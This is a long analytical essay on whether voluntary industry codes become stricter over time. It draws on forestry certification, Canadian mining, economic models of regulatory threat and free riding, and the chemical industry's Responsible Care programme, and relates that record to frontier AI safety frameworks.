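# Do voluntary industry codes tighten over time? The record and what it implies for frontier AI safety frameworks

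## What it means for a voluntary code to tighten

A voluntary code is a set of rules that firms adopt, alone or through an association, without being legally required to. Chemical manufacturers, mining companies, timber growers and online platforms all have such codes, usually on matters like pollution, safety or harmful content, where a government might otherwise write the rules. Some companies write their own codes, and some trade associations write them for their members. Campaigners and governments also draft codes and press firms to sign. In every case, a firm is free to stay out or to leave.

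Many codes begin modestly, since few firms volunteer for burdensome rules. When critics call the rules weak, the drafters promise that they will become stricter. Developers of advanced AI have made that promise since 2023. Testing it against the record requires defining "stricter", because the word can mean several things and people who disagree about a code's history are often measuring different ones.

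### How codes promise to become stricter

The vaguest form of the promise is continuous improvement. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Charter* (2014), a one-page pledge that chief executives sign in support of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, commits each company to "continuously improving our environmental, health and safety performance". This commitment specifies no date or amount. It also applies to the company's performance, not the charter's text, so every signatory could keep it for decades while the charter stayed unchanged.

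A dated target is easier to check. Companies that sign The Climate Pledge commit to reach "net-zero annual carbon emissions by 2040", which means cutting what they emit and paying for offsets (reductions or removals elsewhere) to cancel the rest. Anyone can check in 2040 whether they did, but that is long after the companies were praised for signing, and the answer will depend partly on how good the offsets were.

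Other codes fix a timetable for revision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Commission's AI Office will review the code "at least every two years" and invite signatories to sign any updated text. Signatories may also withdraw at any time. The timetable guarantees a review, but not that the review will tighten the code.

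A code with a "living document" clause can be loosened as well as tightened. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 group of large economies issued in October 2023, has such a clause and "will be reviewed and updated as necessary". Version 3 of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has similar wording: "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." In that version, the company dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

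### What can tighten, and what matters

A voluntary code can tighten in four ways. Its requirements can become more demanding or more precise. It can cover more firms, activities or risks. Verification can improve, for instance when independent audits replace self-reporting. Sanctions can also become heavier. A sanction here is any harmful consequence for a firm that breaks the code, such as bad publicity, expulsion, a higher insurance premium or a fine.

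The range of issues a code covers and the strictness of its requirements can change separately. For years, scholars disagreed about whether competing private codes "race to the bottom" or "ratchet up". In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) traced much of this disagreement to differences in measurement. They compared two programmes that certify American timber, the Forest Stewardship Council, founded by environmental groups, and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, founded by the industry's association, on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. The range of issues each programme addressed hardly changed, but the share of issues with mandatory, specific requirements rose in both, and rose faster in the Forest Stewardship Council. Counting only the issues covered would have missed this tightening.

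Two programmes can address the same topic with very different rules. On the rights of indigenous peoples, the Forest Stewardship Council required free, prior and informed consent, whereas the industry programme required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights. Judge-Lord and colleagues also found that the rules the industry programme added were less likely to cost firms anything, and that many may even have benefited them. Their comparison covers written requirements but not auditing or enforcement, so it cannot show whether logging practices changed.

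A code can also tighten in one area while loosening in another. *Inside the Velvet Glove* (2021) is a long-run study of Towards Sustainable Mining, a Canadian mining industry programme. The programme became unstable when outside conditions changed and membership brought firms fewer benefits. Two kinds of change steadied it, which the researchers call "hollowing" (loosening the parts that were expensive to comply with) and "fortifying" (tightening the parts that were cheap). They conclude that together these changes can keep a code alive while hindering it from dealing with the problem it exists to address. The study covers one programme in one country, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is, but it does show that counting upward revisions is a poor test of whether a code has tightened.

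The outcome that matters is less harm, such as fewer toxic releases, lower carbon emissions or fewer injuries. A stricter text is at best a means to that. Firms may ignore a new rule, or follow it exactly without reducing harm because the rule doesn't address the cause. Harm can also fall while a code stays the same, because a cheaper technology arrives or a law changes. For catastrophic risks from AI, the link between stricter text and less harm is even harder to establish, because nobody wants to wait for the harm to happen to measure it. The evidence has to come from what developers write and do, which is weaker than a falling accident rate.

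### Four possible histories

With the dimensions apart, a code's history on any one of them can go four ways.

- *Tighten*: the code becomes stricter in its requirements, coverage, verification or sanctions.
- *Stall*: the code stays as strict as it was, although its authors promised to raise it.
- *Retreat*: firms weaken or drop the code's requirements, or leave the code.
- *Become law*: binding rules take over the code's content, wholly or partly.

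An unchanged code counts as stalled only if its authors had promised to strengthen it. "Retreat" describes the direction of a change, not whether it was wise, since a firm may drop a rule that turned out to be useless or that drew effort away from something better. A code can also fit more than one of the four categories over time. It can tighten for a decade and then retreat, or stall long before a legislature takes it over. Because the last definition includes the word "partly", a code counts as becoming law even if the law adopts only its mildest provision and leaves out everything that made the code demanding.

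### Frontier safety frameworks and the case for starting small

In AI, the relevant codes are frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers of the most capable models say how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and would need to block such use before letting anyone use the model. METR also wanted each policy to include a pause commitment, a promise to halt development or deployment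 if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025.

Serious defenders of these frameworks make the incrementalist argument that modest voluntary frameworks are worth having because they will improve and lead to binding rules. They do not claim that the frameworks are enough on their own. METR revised its proposal in October 2023, after readers worried that it would sound like an alternative to regulation, and wrote in the revised version that it expects voluntary commitments "will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

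Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025, has given the clearest account of how that might happen. He names three goals.

One use of a voluntary code is as a forcing function inside the company, which makes people act sooner and with more focus than they otherwise would. Suppose a developer has publicly declared that a model with ability X is unsafe without safeguard Y. Falling short of Y is now embarrassing. Building Y may need help from a dozen teams with other priorities, and whoever is in charge of it can point to the declaration. Karnofsky stresses that this doesn't require an unbreakable commitment, only a company that would rather not be caught below its own standard.

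A voluntary code can also serve as a testbed for regulation. In 2023 METR set out how it hoped this would happen, in enough detail to check. Within a few months, more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy. Third parties would then compare and criticise the policies while developers learned from running the tests. Eventually more than one developer would have a strong policy with a record of use, and regulators could draw on the practices and the people who had carried them out. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, so it did not expect governments simply to copy the policies. In Karnofsky's version, the voluntary practices would serve as a floor for the law if political will turned out to be strong, and might be the best protection available if it turned out to be weak.

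His remaining goal is common knowledge about risk, meaning a shared, public understanding of what models can do, which abilities would be dangerous and what might contain them. Conditional promises, which Karnofsky calls "if-then commitments", help with this. As Zhang and colleagues summarise his case, such commitments let people prepare for catastrophe without first agreeing that it is near. Somebody who thinks the danger is close and somebody who thinks it is fanciful can both agree to stop if a test detects it. This depends on the test working, which METR admitted in 2023 nobody could be sure of.

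A large voluntary pause is absent from the list, and Karnofsky says it was never a core goal. METR's proposal even described scenarios in which a developer might continue if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Showing that no company will stop alone therefore does not refute the defenders' argument. But their argument also implies that the promise to pause, the strictest-sounding one in the frameworks, matters less than a casual reader would suppose.

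In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from February 2025, Peter Wildeford calls voluntary commitments "a crucial stage in a well-established process". Companies first write internal policies. Governments and industry then agree on broad goals, as they did in the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Workable methods become best practice, and where best practice is too weak or too few firms follow it, legislators write it into law, perhaps with additions. Wildeford's precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their associations, and these later became the basis for the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules.

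Wildeford also gives two reasons to think this sequence is a good one. First, rules written before a technology is well understood often work badly, and a voluntary trial shows whether a practice is workable before a law requires it. Second, a voluntary practice can acquire legal force without a statute. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers take becomes a standard that a judge can apply to a developer that didn't take it.

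### What would count for the argument, and against it

The argument for frameworks holds only if they produce stricter conduct or better law than would have come without them, and do so in time. The best evidence would be revisions that added burdensome requirements or independent checks before any law compelled them. Evidence that firms inside a code did better than similar firms outside it would also help, as would laws that adopted a code's demanding parts along with its easy ones.

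Evidence that codes stall or retreat when a promise starts to cost money would count against the claim that they tighten. So would the Canadian mining pattern, in which cheap requirements are strengthened while expensive ones are weakened. More awkwardly, a voluntary code may delay the law it should prepare for, because legislators decide that the industry is already handling the problem. Weakening one code could also lead to the weakening of others. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the research organisation GovAI worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still judged honesty about constraints better than keeping promises on paper that a company will not follow in practice, which is a good reason not to assume that a weaker text always means weaker conduct.

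Wildeford's own essay contains some of the counter-evidence. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the commitment in 2025. AI developers may have only a few years to work out their standards, while aviation had decades. He also cites the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, to argue that an industry can learn only from disasters that somebody survives. But the collapse is also a case of a catastrophe leading to law with no voluntary code involved.

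Defenders of the frameworks should also say what would count as failure. If they take a stricter revision as evidence that frameworks improve and a looser one as evidence that developers are learning, no record could count against their view. METR's 2023 sequence is valuable here because METR wrote it down before anyone knew how things would turn out.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Aviation comes to mind as a precedent because it ended up with a well-known regulator. Voluntary codes that faded away left no agency behind, and few people had a reason to write their history. Anyone who traces today's safety laws back to their origins will therefore find the codes that tightened into law, regardless of how many others did not.

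The share of safety laws that began as voluntary codes can be very different from the share of voluntary codes that become law. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that industries wrote 200 voluntary codes and governments passed 20 safety laws, 18 of which each adopted the content of a different code. Then 90 per cent of the laws began as voluntary codes, so it would be true to call this a common path, even though only 9 per cent of the codes became law. Wildeford's claim about aviation and safety standards is likewise about the origins of existing rules. Someone deciding how much to rely on a current framework needs to know what share of codes become law, and success stories alone can't show that, however many there are.

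Critics also draw on a biased sample. A company abandoning a famous pledge is more likely to make the news than a code that cuts accidents slightly each year, so a list of broken promises is no more representative than a list of successes. The well-known successes often followed a disaster or came while a government was visibly preparing to legislate, so fear of another disaster or of legislation may have caused improvements credited to the code.

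The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. For example, a study could include every firm in an industry, whether or not it joined the code, or every company that had set a climate target by a certain year. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 are such a sample, because their names were public before any of them could keep or break its commitments.

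## Theory: when firms have reason to make their own code stricter

A stricter code costs its members money, so they need a reason to accept one. Economists have mostly looked for that reason in what firms expect to happen if they don't, such as a law, a boycott or blame for somebody else's accident. Their models are simple and no real industry matches them, but they produce fairly definite, testable predictions about when a code will tighten.

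### The threat of regulation

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluting firm that can agree on a level of pollution control or leave the matter to a legislature, which may or may not pass a law. With one firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. The agreed level of control is generally higher when a law is more likely.

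An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an effort of *a* costs the firm *a*². A law would require an effort of 10, which costs 100, and would pass with probability *p*. A firm that refuses a code therefore faces an expected cost of 100*p*, so it will accept a code that requires effort *a* only if *a*² ≤ 100*p*, or *a* ≤ 10√*p*.

The regulator also has a minimum it will accept. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 20 to the public. The net benefit, 20*a* − *a*², is then greatest at an effort of 10, so the law would require that amount. A law yields a net benefit of 100 and no law yields nothing, so the regulator can expect 100*p* without a code and will reject any code worth less than that.

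| Chance of a law | Most the firm accepts | Least the regulator accepts | Average effort with no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2 |

Both sides of the argument about voluntary codes can find support in the middle row, because the result depends on whether the firm or the regulator bargains better. A code at 7.1 produces more effort than a 50% chance of legislation would on average. The firm would accept it because its costs rise steeply with effort, so it would rather make a moderate effort for certain than risk having to make the full one. A code at 2.9 produces much less effort, but the regulator would still sign it.

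The code loosens as the threat of legislation fades. A firm that accepted 8.9 when a law looked likely would accept at most 4.5 once the chance of one fell to 0.2. It can usually weaken its commitment because such agreements are generally not legally binding, as Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. In this model, the code tightens while the threat grows, but nothing keeps it strict afterward, so a firm will keep a promise of future strictness only to the extent that the threat at that time gives it reason to.

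Pressure for stricter codes can also come from consumers. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) consider consumers who would gain from a law but find it hard to organise and lobby for one. Firms can restrain themselves just enough that the remaining gain isn't worth the effort of campaigning. On this account, anything that makes campaigning easier should make voluntary restraint stricter. They also found that a greater threat of regulation led firms to release smaller amounts of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat. The proxy is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

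By the time of Segerson's 2018 review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, several scholars had argued that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. This is a problem for anyone who wants a code to lead to a law, because the code may weaken the threat that keeps it strict.

### How a code can pre-empt a stricter law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) takes the probability of legislation as given. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise that probability through work such as producing evidence that a law is needed to control the pollution. This work takes resources, so the regulator does more of it when a law would achieve more. If a firm has already cleaned up a little, a law would achieve less, so the regulator does less of this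 work and a law becomes less likely.

With the earlier numbers, the effect can be large. Suppose that raising the chance of a law to *p* costs the regulator 62.5*p*². If the firm does nothing, a law would add 100 to the public's benefit, and the regulator does best by raising *p* to 0.8. If the firm voluntarily makes an effort of 5, the public already has 75 of that benefit, so a law would add only 25 and the regulator stops at 0.2. By doing half of what the law would have required, the firm cuts the chance of the law by three quarters and halves its own expected cost, from 80 to 40.

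The public can still gain even though average effort falls from 8 to 6. An effort of 5 is now certain and the regulator spends much less on politics, so the expected net benefit rises from 40 to 77.5. Fleckinger and Glachant find more generally that self-regulation improves welfare where legislation is the regulator's only tool. Where the regulator would otherwise have used the threat of a law to negotiate an agreement, self-regulation reduces welfare because it weakens the regulator's bargaining position. In the example, the most effort the firm would agree to drops from 8.9 to 6.3.

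These results depend on how the model is set up. When Fleckinger and Glachant fixed the chance of a law and let the regulator influence the law's strictness instead, self-regulation made no difference to welfare. They also note that an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the regulator tries legislation first and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails, gave the opposite result to theirs.

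Their model also leaves out the testbed argument, that experience with a code makes a good law easier to write and pass. With this argument added, that experience would have to cut the regulator's costs to a quarter for the chance of a law to stay at 0.8 after the firm's effort of 5. A code reduces the need for a law but may also make one easier to pass, so the disagreement between those who expect codes to lead to law and those who expect codes to prevent it is partly about which effect is larger.

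### A reputation that every firm shares

Firms also restrain themselves because outsiders can't easily tell them apart. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) gives the example of the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' shares also fell, including those of companies that had spent money on preventing accidents. Nuclear operators are even more affected by what happens to one another. When firms share a reputation like this, a careful firm has a reason to want its competitors to be careful too.

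Each firm also has a reason to leave compliance to the others. Suppose ten firms can each comply with a code at a cost of 4, and each firm's compliance creates 10 of industry reputation, which all ten share equally. If all comply, each receives 10 and pays 4, for a gain of 6. A firm that drops out saves 4 and loses only 1, its share of the reputation it would have created, so it is 3 better off whatever the others do. If the other nine comply, it gains 9 instead of 6. Since every firm has the same incentive, all ten drop out and gain nothing. Compliance is worthwhile only if the sanction for dropping out is above 3.

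If the code in this example becomes twice as strict, compliance costs each firm 8 and creates 20 of reputation. Each of the ten firms would gain 12 if all complied, but dropping out now saves a firm 6. A sanction of 4, which was enough to keep firms complying with the old code, is now too small. An association that tightens its requirements without increasing its sanctions is therefore likely to see compliance fall.

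Larger firms have more reason to comply because they receive more of the benefit to the industry's reputation. A firm that receives half of it would get back 5 of the 10 that its own compliance creates, which is more than the 4 that compliance costs, so it would comply without any sanction. Nash makes a similar observation about American trade associations in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The chemical, oil and forestry industries, which had environmental codes, were dominated by a few very large firms that bore much of the damage when the public thought badly of the whole industry. Of the thousands of national trade associations, she counted only about seven with such a code.

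A code can survive free riding if enough firms fear the regulation that would otherwise follow. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson 2003) considers two identical firms that together emit 20 units of pollution. The regulator will tax both unless they voluntarily reduce their combined emissions to a target. If only one firm joins the agreement, it has to make the whole reduction. Their profits are as follows:

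| | Target of 16 units | Target of 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 96 each | 84 each |
| One joins | 84 for the joiner, 100 for the other | 36 for the joiner, 100 for the other |
| Neither joins, and both pay the tax | 64 each | 36 each |

With a target of 16, one firm joins and the other free rides. The joiner still meets the target, because it earns 84 by carrying the whole burden and would earn only 64 under the tax. With a stricter target of 12, it earns 36 either way, so the agreement may fail. Here too, a firm has less incentive to carry on alone as the target gets stricter.

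One remedy is to bring a code into force only if enough firms sign. In the ten-firm example, if the code required all ten signatures, a firm that refused would forgo 6 instead of gaining 3. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) finds that when signatories benefit somewhat more than outsiders do, an agreement can be stable only with a minimum participation rule. The rule gets firms to sign, but it doesn't stop them from ignoring the code after they sign.

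### Codes as clubs, and who joins them

Another way to deal with free riding is to stop sharing the reputation. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary codes as clubs, for example in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). Only members receive a club's benefit, which here is a badge that customers, regulators and neighbours recognise and reward. If each firm in the example kept the full 10 in reputation that its own compliance created, it would gain 6 by complying and nothing by staying out, and the club would need no sanction other than exclusion.

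Potoski and Prakash distinguish two problems that such a club has to solve, attracting members and stopping them from shirking once they have joined. Stricter requirements make the club's badge more impressive but put some firms off, and few people recognise a badge that few firms hold. The club can limit shirking through outside audits, publication of the results and penalties. It has reason to tighten its requirements when its audience would notice the difference and pay for it. If the audience can't tell a demanding badge from an easy one, firms waste the extra money they spend to earn the demanding one.

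A club without checks tends to attract firms that don't intend to comply. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a firm when every member complies, and loses value in proportion as fewer do. Complying costs 4. A firm that doesn't comply gains as long as membership is worth anything. An honest firm gains only while membership is worth more than 4, so once fewer than 40 per cent of members comply, the honest ones leave. This is adverse selection, and the firms with the worst records have the most to gain from joining. Lenox reports that dirtier chemical firms tended to join Responsible Care.

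Moral hazard can make this worse. A firm may join sincerely and then relax because membership protects it. Lenox notes that following an industry code can help a company show in court that it wasn't negligent, even if its environmental performance is below average. Wildeford sees the courts' attention to common practice as a point in favour of voluntary codes, but Lenox worries that if members cut their efforts together, the "best practice" against which courts measure them will decline too. He argues that codes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from both problems, drawing on his research with Andrew King and Jennifer Nash, which included a comparison of four trade associations' programmes.

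Penalties are hard to arrange, however, because antitrust law limits what competitors may do to one another and a firm facing a penalty can leave the association. Nash describes a partial answer, which is to enforce the code through commercial relationships. A company can leave an association more easily than it can do without its suppliers. The American chemical distributors' code, for example, told members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

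### Who decides how strict the code is

Even firms that all want a code will disagree about how strict it should be. Suppose the strictest code each of ten firms would tolerate ranges from level 1 to level 10, with one firm at each level. If every rule needs unanimous consent, the code stops at 1. A majority vote could raise it to 5, which six firms would tolerate, but the other four could resign. Nash points out that trade associations depend on members' fees and are constantly preoccupied with keeping members. The codes she studied generally let each company meet its commitments in its own way and at its own pace, and they set no performance standards beyond obeying the law. One would expect such broad aims and loose duties from drafters who need to keep every member.

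*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) examines a regulator negotiating with several firms. In its model, the firm with "the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control" essentially determines the outcome, so an industry's average willingness to act may be a poor predictor of the agreement it will reach.

Firms ahead of the rest may prefer a stricter rule. A company that already makes an effort of 5 pays nothing extra if everyone has to make it, while a rival that has done nothing must now spend 25. Innes and Sam (2008) note that raising rivals' costs can motivate voluntary action if the action encourages government to tighten its standards. Unlike a firm trying to pre-empt regulation, the leader wants a law, but only at the level it has already reached. At an effort of 10 it would have to spend another 75, and it has no more reason than anybody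 else to welcome that. A leader may also favour rules that are hard on small competitors, whether or not the rules do much to reduce harm.

### Comparing firms in public, and escalating when they don't cooperate

Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000), in *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, proposed using competition among firms to tighten labor standards in the factories that supply multinational companies. Each firm would disclose its wages, hours and working conditions to a certified monitor. Monitors would rank firms on current performance and on how fast they were improving, and publish the rankings and their methods. The best performance so far would set the standard, which would rise as the leaders improved.

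Monitors would compete as well, because a firm with a good record would want a demanding monitor to confirm it. Sabel and colleagues were responding to a weakness in ordinary codes, which let an indifferent company adopt vague language about its intentions and hire a compliant auditor to vouch for its sincerity. They wanted enforceable standards backed by sanctions and did not rely on goodwill. Their paper uses partial precedents to support a design that had not itself been tried.

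The legal scholar Ian Ayres, in *Monetize Labor Practices*, liked the competition but disliked the ratchet. He argued that manufacturers will be less willing to cooperate if they come to believe that nothing they do will ever be enough. A factory owner who paid more than others in similar countries might escape criticism one year but still be targeted the next. Ayres also thought the monitors' verdicts would be too vague for anyone to check. He preferred publishing one number, the average hourly labour cost of making a product, and accepted that this could lower standards if shoppers decided that some workers earned too much. His objection to the ratchet probably has most force for firms in the middle of the ranking, because they want to know how much is enough, while the leaders gain from every new comparison.

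In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite had already described an enforcement pyramid, a way for regulators to reward cooperation without being naive about it. The regulator starts at the wide base, with persuasion and advice. If a firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases are handled at the base because firms know the regulator can escalate.

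Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for kinds of regulation. Self-regulation is at the base. Above it is enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them, and above that are ordinary rules with increasingly automatic punishment. The regulator's next step depends on the firm's conduct, so the firm still has a reason to comply long after it has signed, whereas in the threat model the chance of a law may fade for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only close a company down will rarely dare to do it, and firms know that. A trade association on its own has only the lower part of a pyramid, since it can advise, embarrass and expel members but do nothing more severe.

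### What the evidence should show

If firms tighten their codes because of the threat of regulation, requirements should rise while legislation is advancing, and stop rising or be loosened after a bill fails or a government less interested in regulation takes office. A code that kept adding expensive requirements through years with no prospect of a law would be evidence against this model and for the view that firms improve their codes because they learn.

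If nobody checks compliance with a code, its members should do no better than similar non-members, and may have worse records when they join. Independent audits and real penalties should change that. If the code's requirements rise while sanctions stay the same, the gap between what it requires and what members do should widen.

Codes that need broad agreement should grow mainly by adding rules that place little burden on most members, as in the Canadian mining programme. Small groups of leading firms should be able to adopt more demanding rules. Public rankings should lead firms near the top to improve. Whether lower-ranked firms also improve should depend partly on whether they can see a level at which the criticism would stop.

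Pre-emption is harder to test, because a weak code with no law behind it has two possible explanations. The code may have removed the pressure to legislate. Or, as Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, government may have turned to a weak voluntary scheme because political opposition had already made anything stronger impossible. Telling these apart requires knowing whether legislators were ready to act before the code appeared, and whether they then cited the code as their reason for stopping. The leading firms' lobbying is also evidence of their motive. Firms trying to raise their rivals' costs should support a law that matches their own practice and oppose one that goes beyond it, while firms using a code to pre-empt legislation should oppose both.

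## Comparing members with non-members: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, is a good test of the prediction that members of an unchecked code will do no better than similar firms outside it. In the United States only part of the industry joined, and since 1987 the government has collected figures on toxic emissions from both members' and non-members' plants. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a study discussed below, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt the code at about the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. Responsible Care also moved from self-assessment to compulsory outside audits, so researchers could look for a change when the audits began.

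### The Canadian start

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole, so its own good conduct hardly affected its reputation. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme of the same name to this realisation by Dow and several other large producers.

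The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had issued a statement of policy in 1979, three years after an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, began a run of bad publicity for the industry. It was a single page of good intentions, and no member had to sign it. A dozen companies signed publicly in 1983, as the extent of the chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State became clearer. When the association asked the rest to follow, several hesitated because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement as the standard for whether the company had been careful enough. Wildeford counts this legal effect as an advantage of voluntary codes, but here it made companies reluctant to sign.

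The Bhopal disaster of 1984 and a poll that showed wide public distrust led the association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership that year. It hoped to forestall restrictive laws, since the Canadian government was already reviewing its main statute on toxic substances. Members' experts then drafted six codes of practice covering each stage of a chemical's life, from research to waste disposal. They submitted the drafts to a panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, and each draft went through six or seven rounds. The finished codes had 152 elements.

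Verification came later. The association began collecting and publishing data on emissions and waste in 1991 and made this compulsory in 1993. It required internal audits in 1993 and introduced outside verification in 1994. Sanctions changed least, although the association asked one company to leave for not carrying out the required public outreach.

In fifteen years, a one-page statement became a detailed, externally verified code, which is what defenders of modest first commitments hope for. It is harder to say whether the code reduced harm. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute the fall to several causes, including compulsory government reporting and legal limits on some chemicals. The people they interviewed, including outsiders, thought the programme had helped ensure that all members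 cut emissions, not only the leaders. But the association's members had more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there was no comparable group of non-members to show what would have happened without the programme.

### Self-reporting in the United States

The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. All members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

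The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what they had to achieve. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant the association had hired to add up the results knew how any individual company was doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, tested the programme's openness by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and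 Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

The association tightened the rules in small steps, listed below with Nash's dates up to 2000 and those of Li and colleagues from 2002.

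| Year | Change | What tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Companies may have a team of industry managers and outsiders check that they have the required systems | Verification |
| 1996 | The board sets a deadline of the end of 1999 for carrying out every practice, and has the names of lagging companies passed to one of its committees | Requirements, sanctions |
| 1998 | Each company must set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly | Requirements, verification |
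| 2000 | The association decides to rank members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them | Sanctions |
| 2002 | The association adopts a security code and approves compulsory third-party certification | Coverage, verification |
| 2005–2007 | Members go through the first round of certification | Verification |
| 2012 | The association approves codes on process safety and product safety | Requirements |

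Several of these changes were weaker than they look in a table. The optional check of 1994 would confirm that a company had a plan for responding to transport accidents, but not that the plan was any good. The only sanction was embarrassment in front of other members. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, but the association said it had expelled nobody, and Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it still never had.

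### Why the association turned to outside auditors

The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did in 2002. A code can therefore lose most of its added value without being weakened, because the law catches up with it. These percentages don't show whether legislators borrowed from the code or arrived at similar rules on their own. The government's workplace safety agency, for example, introduced a rule on process safety in 1992 in response to Bhopal, the same disaster that had prompted the code.

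The magazine gives other reasons for the overhaul: performance had levelled off in some areas, the programme fitted poorly with how companies ran their businesses, and few outsiders recognised or supported it, which led to calls for independent oversight. None of these reasons involves a pending law, which counts somewhat against the view that firms tighten codes only when legislation threatens. It fits the view that they do so when membership no longer impresses outsiders. Even so, certification was among the most fiercely debated parts of the overhaul within the association.

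Under the new arrangement, each company runs a management system, which is a cycle of setting policy, planning, acting, checking the results and correcting problems. The system must conform either to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* or to an alternative that incorporates ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Independent auditors certify the system, and companies must renew their certificates every three years. Certification confirms that a company has procedures for reducing emissions, but not that its emissions are low.

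Coverage widened in the same period. A subcommittee was already working on security guidance before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and it issued fairly detailed recommendations within weeks of them, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. A second trade association, which represents makers of specialty chemicals, licensed the programme and made it compulsory for its members.

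On paper, then, the American programme tightened repeatedly between 1994 and 2012, mostly in verification, while its sanctions stayed weak.

### Who joined, and how fast they cleaned up

Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so a difference between members and non-members may not be an effect of the programme. If members pollute more, the programme may have made them careless, or dirty firms may have been more eager to join. Lower pollution among members could mean that the programme worked, or that responsible firms signed up to something they were already doing. Every study of Responsible Care has had to deal with this problem, which is called self-selection.

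King and Lenox published the first large comparison in 2000. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. The number of member firms in their data grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

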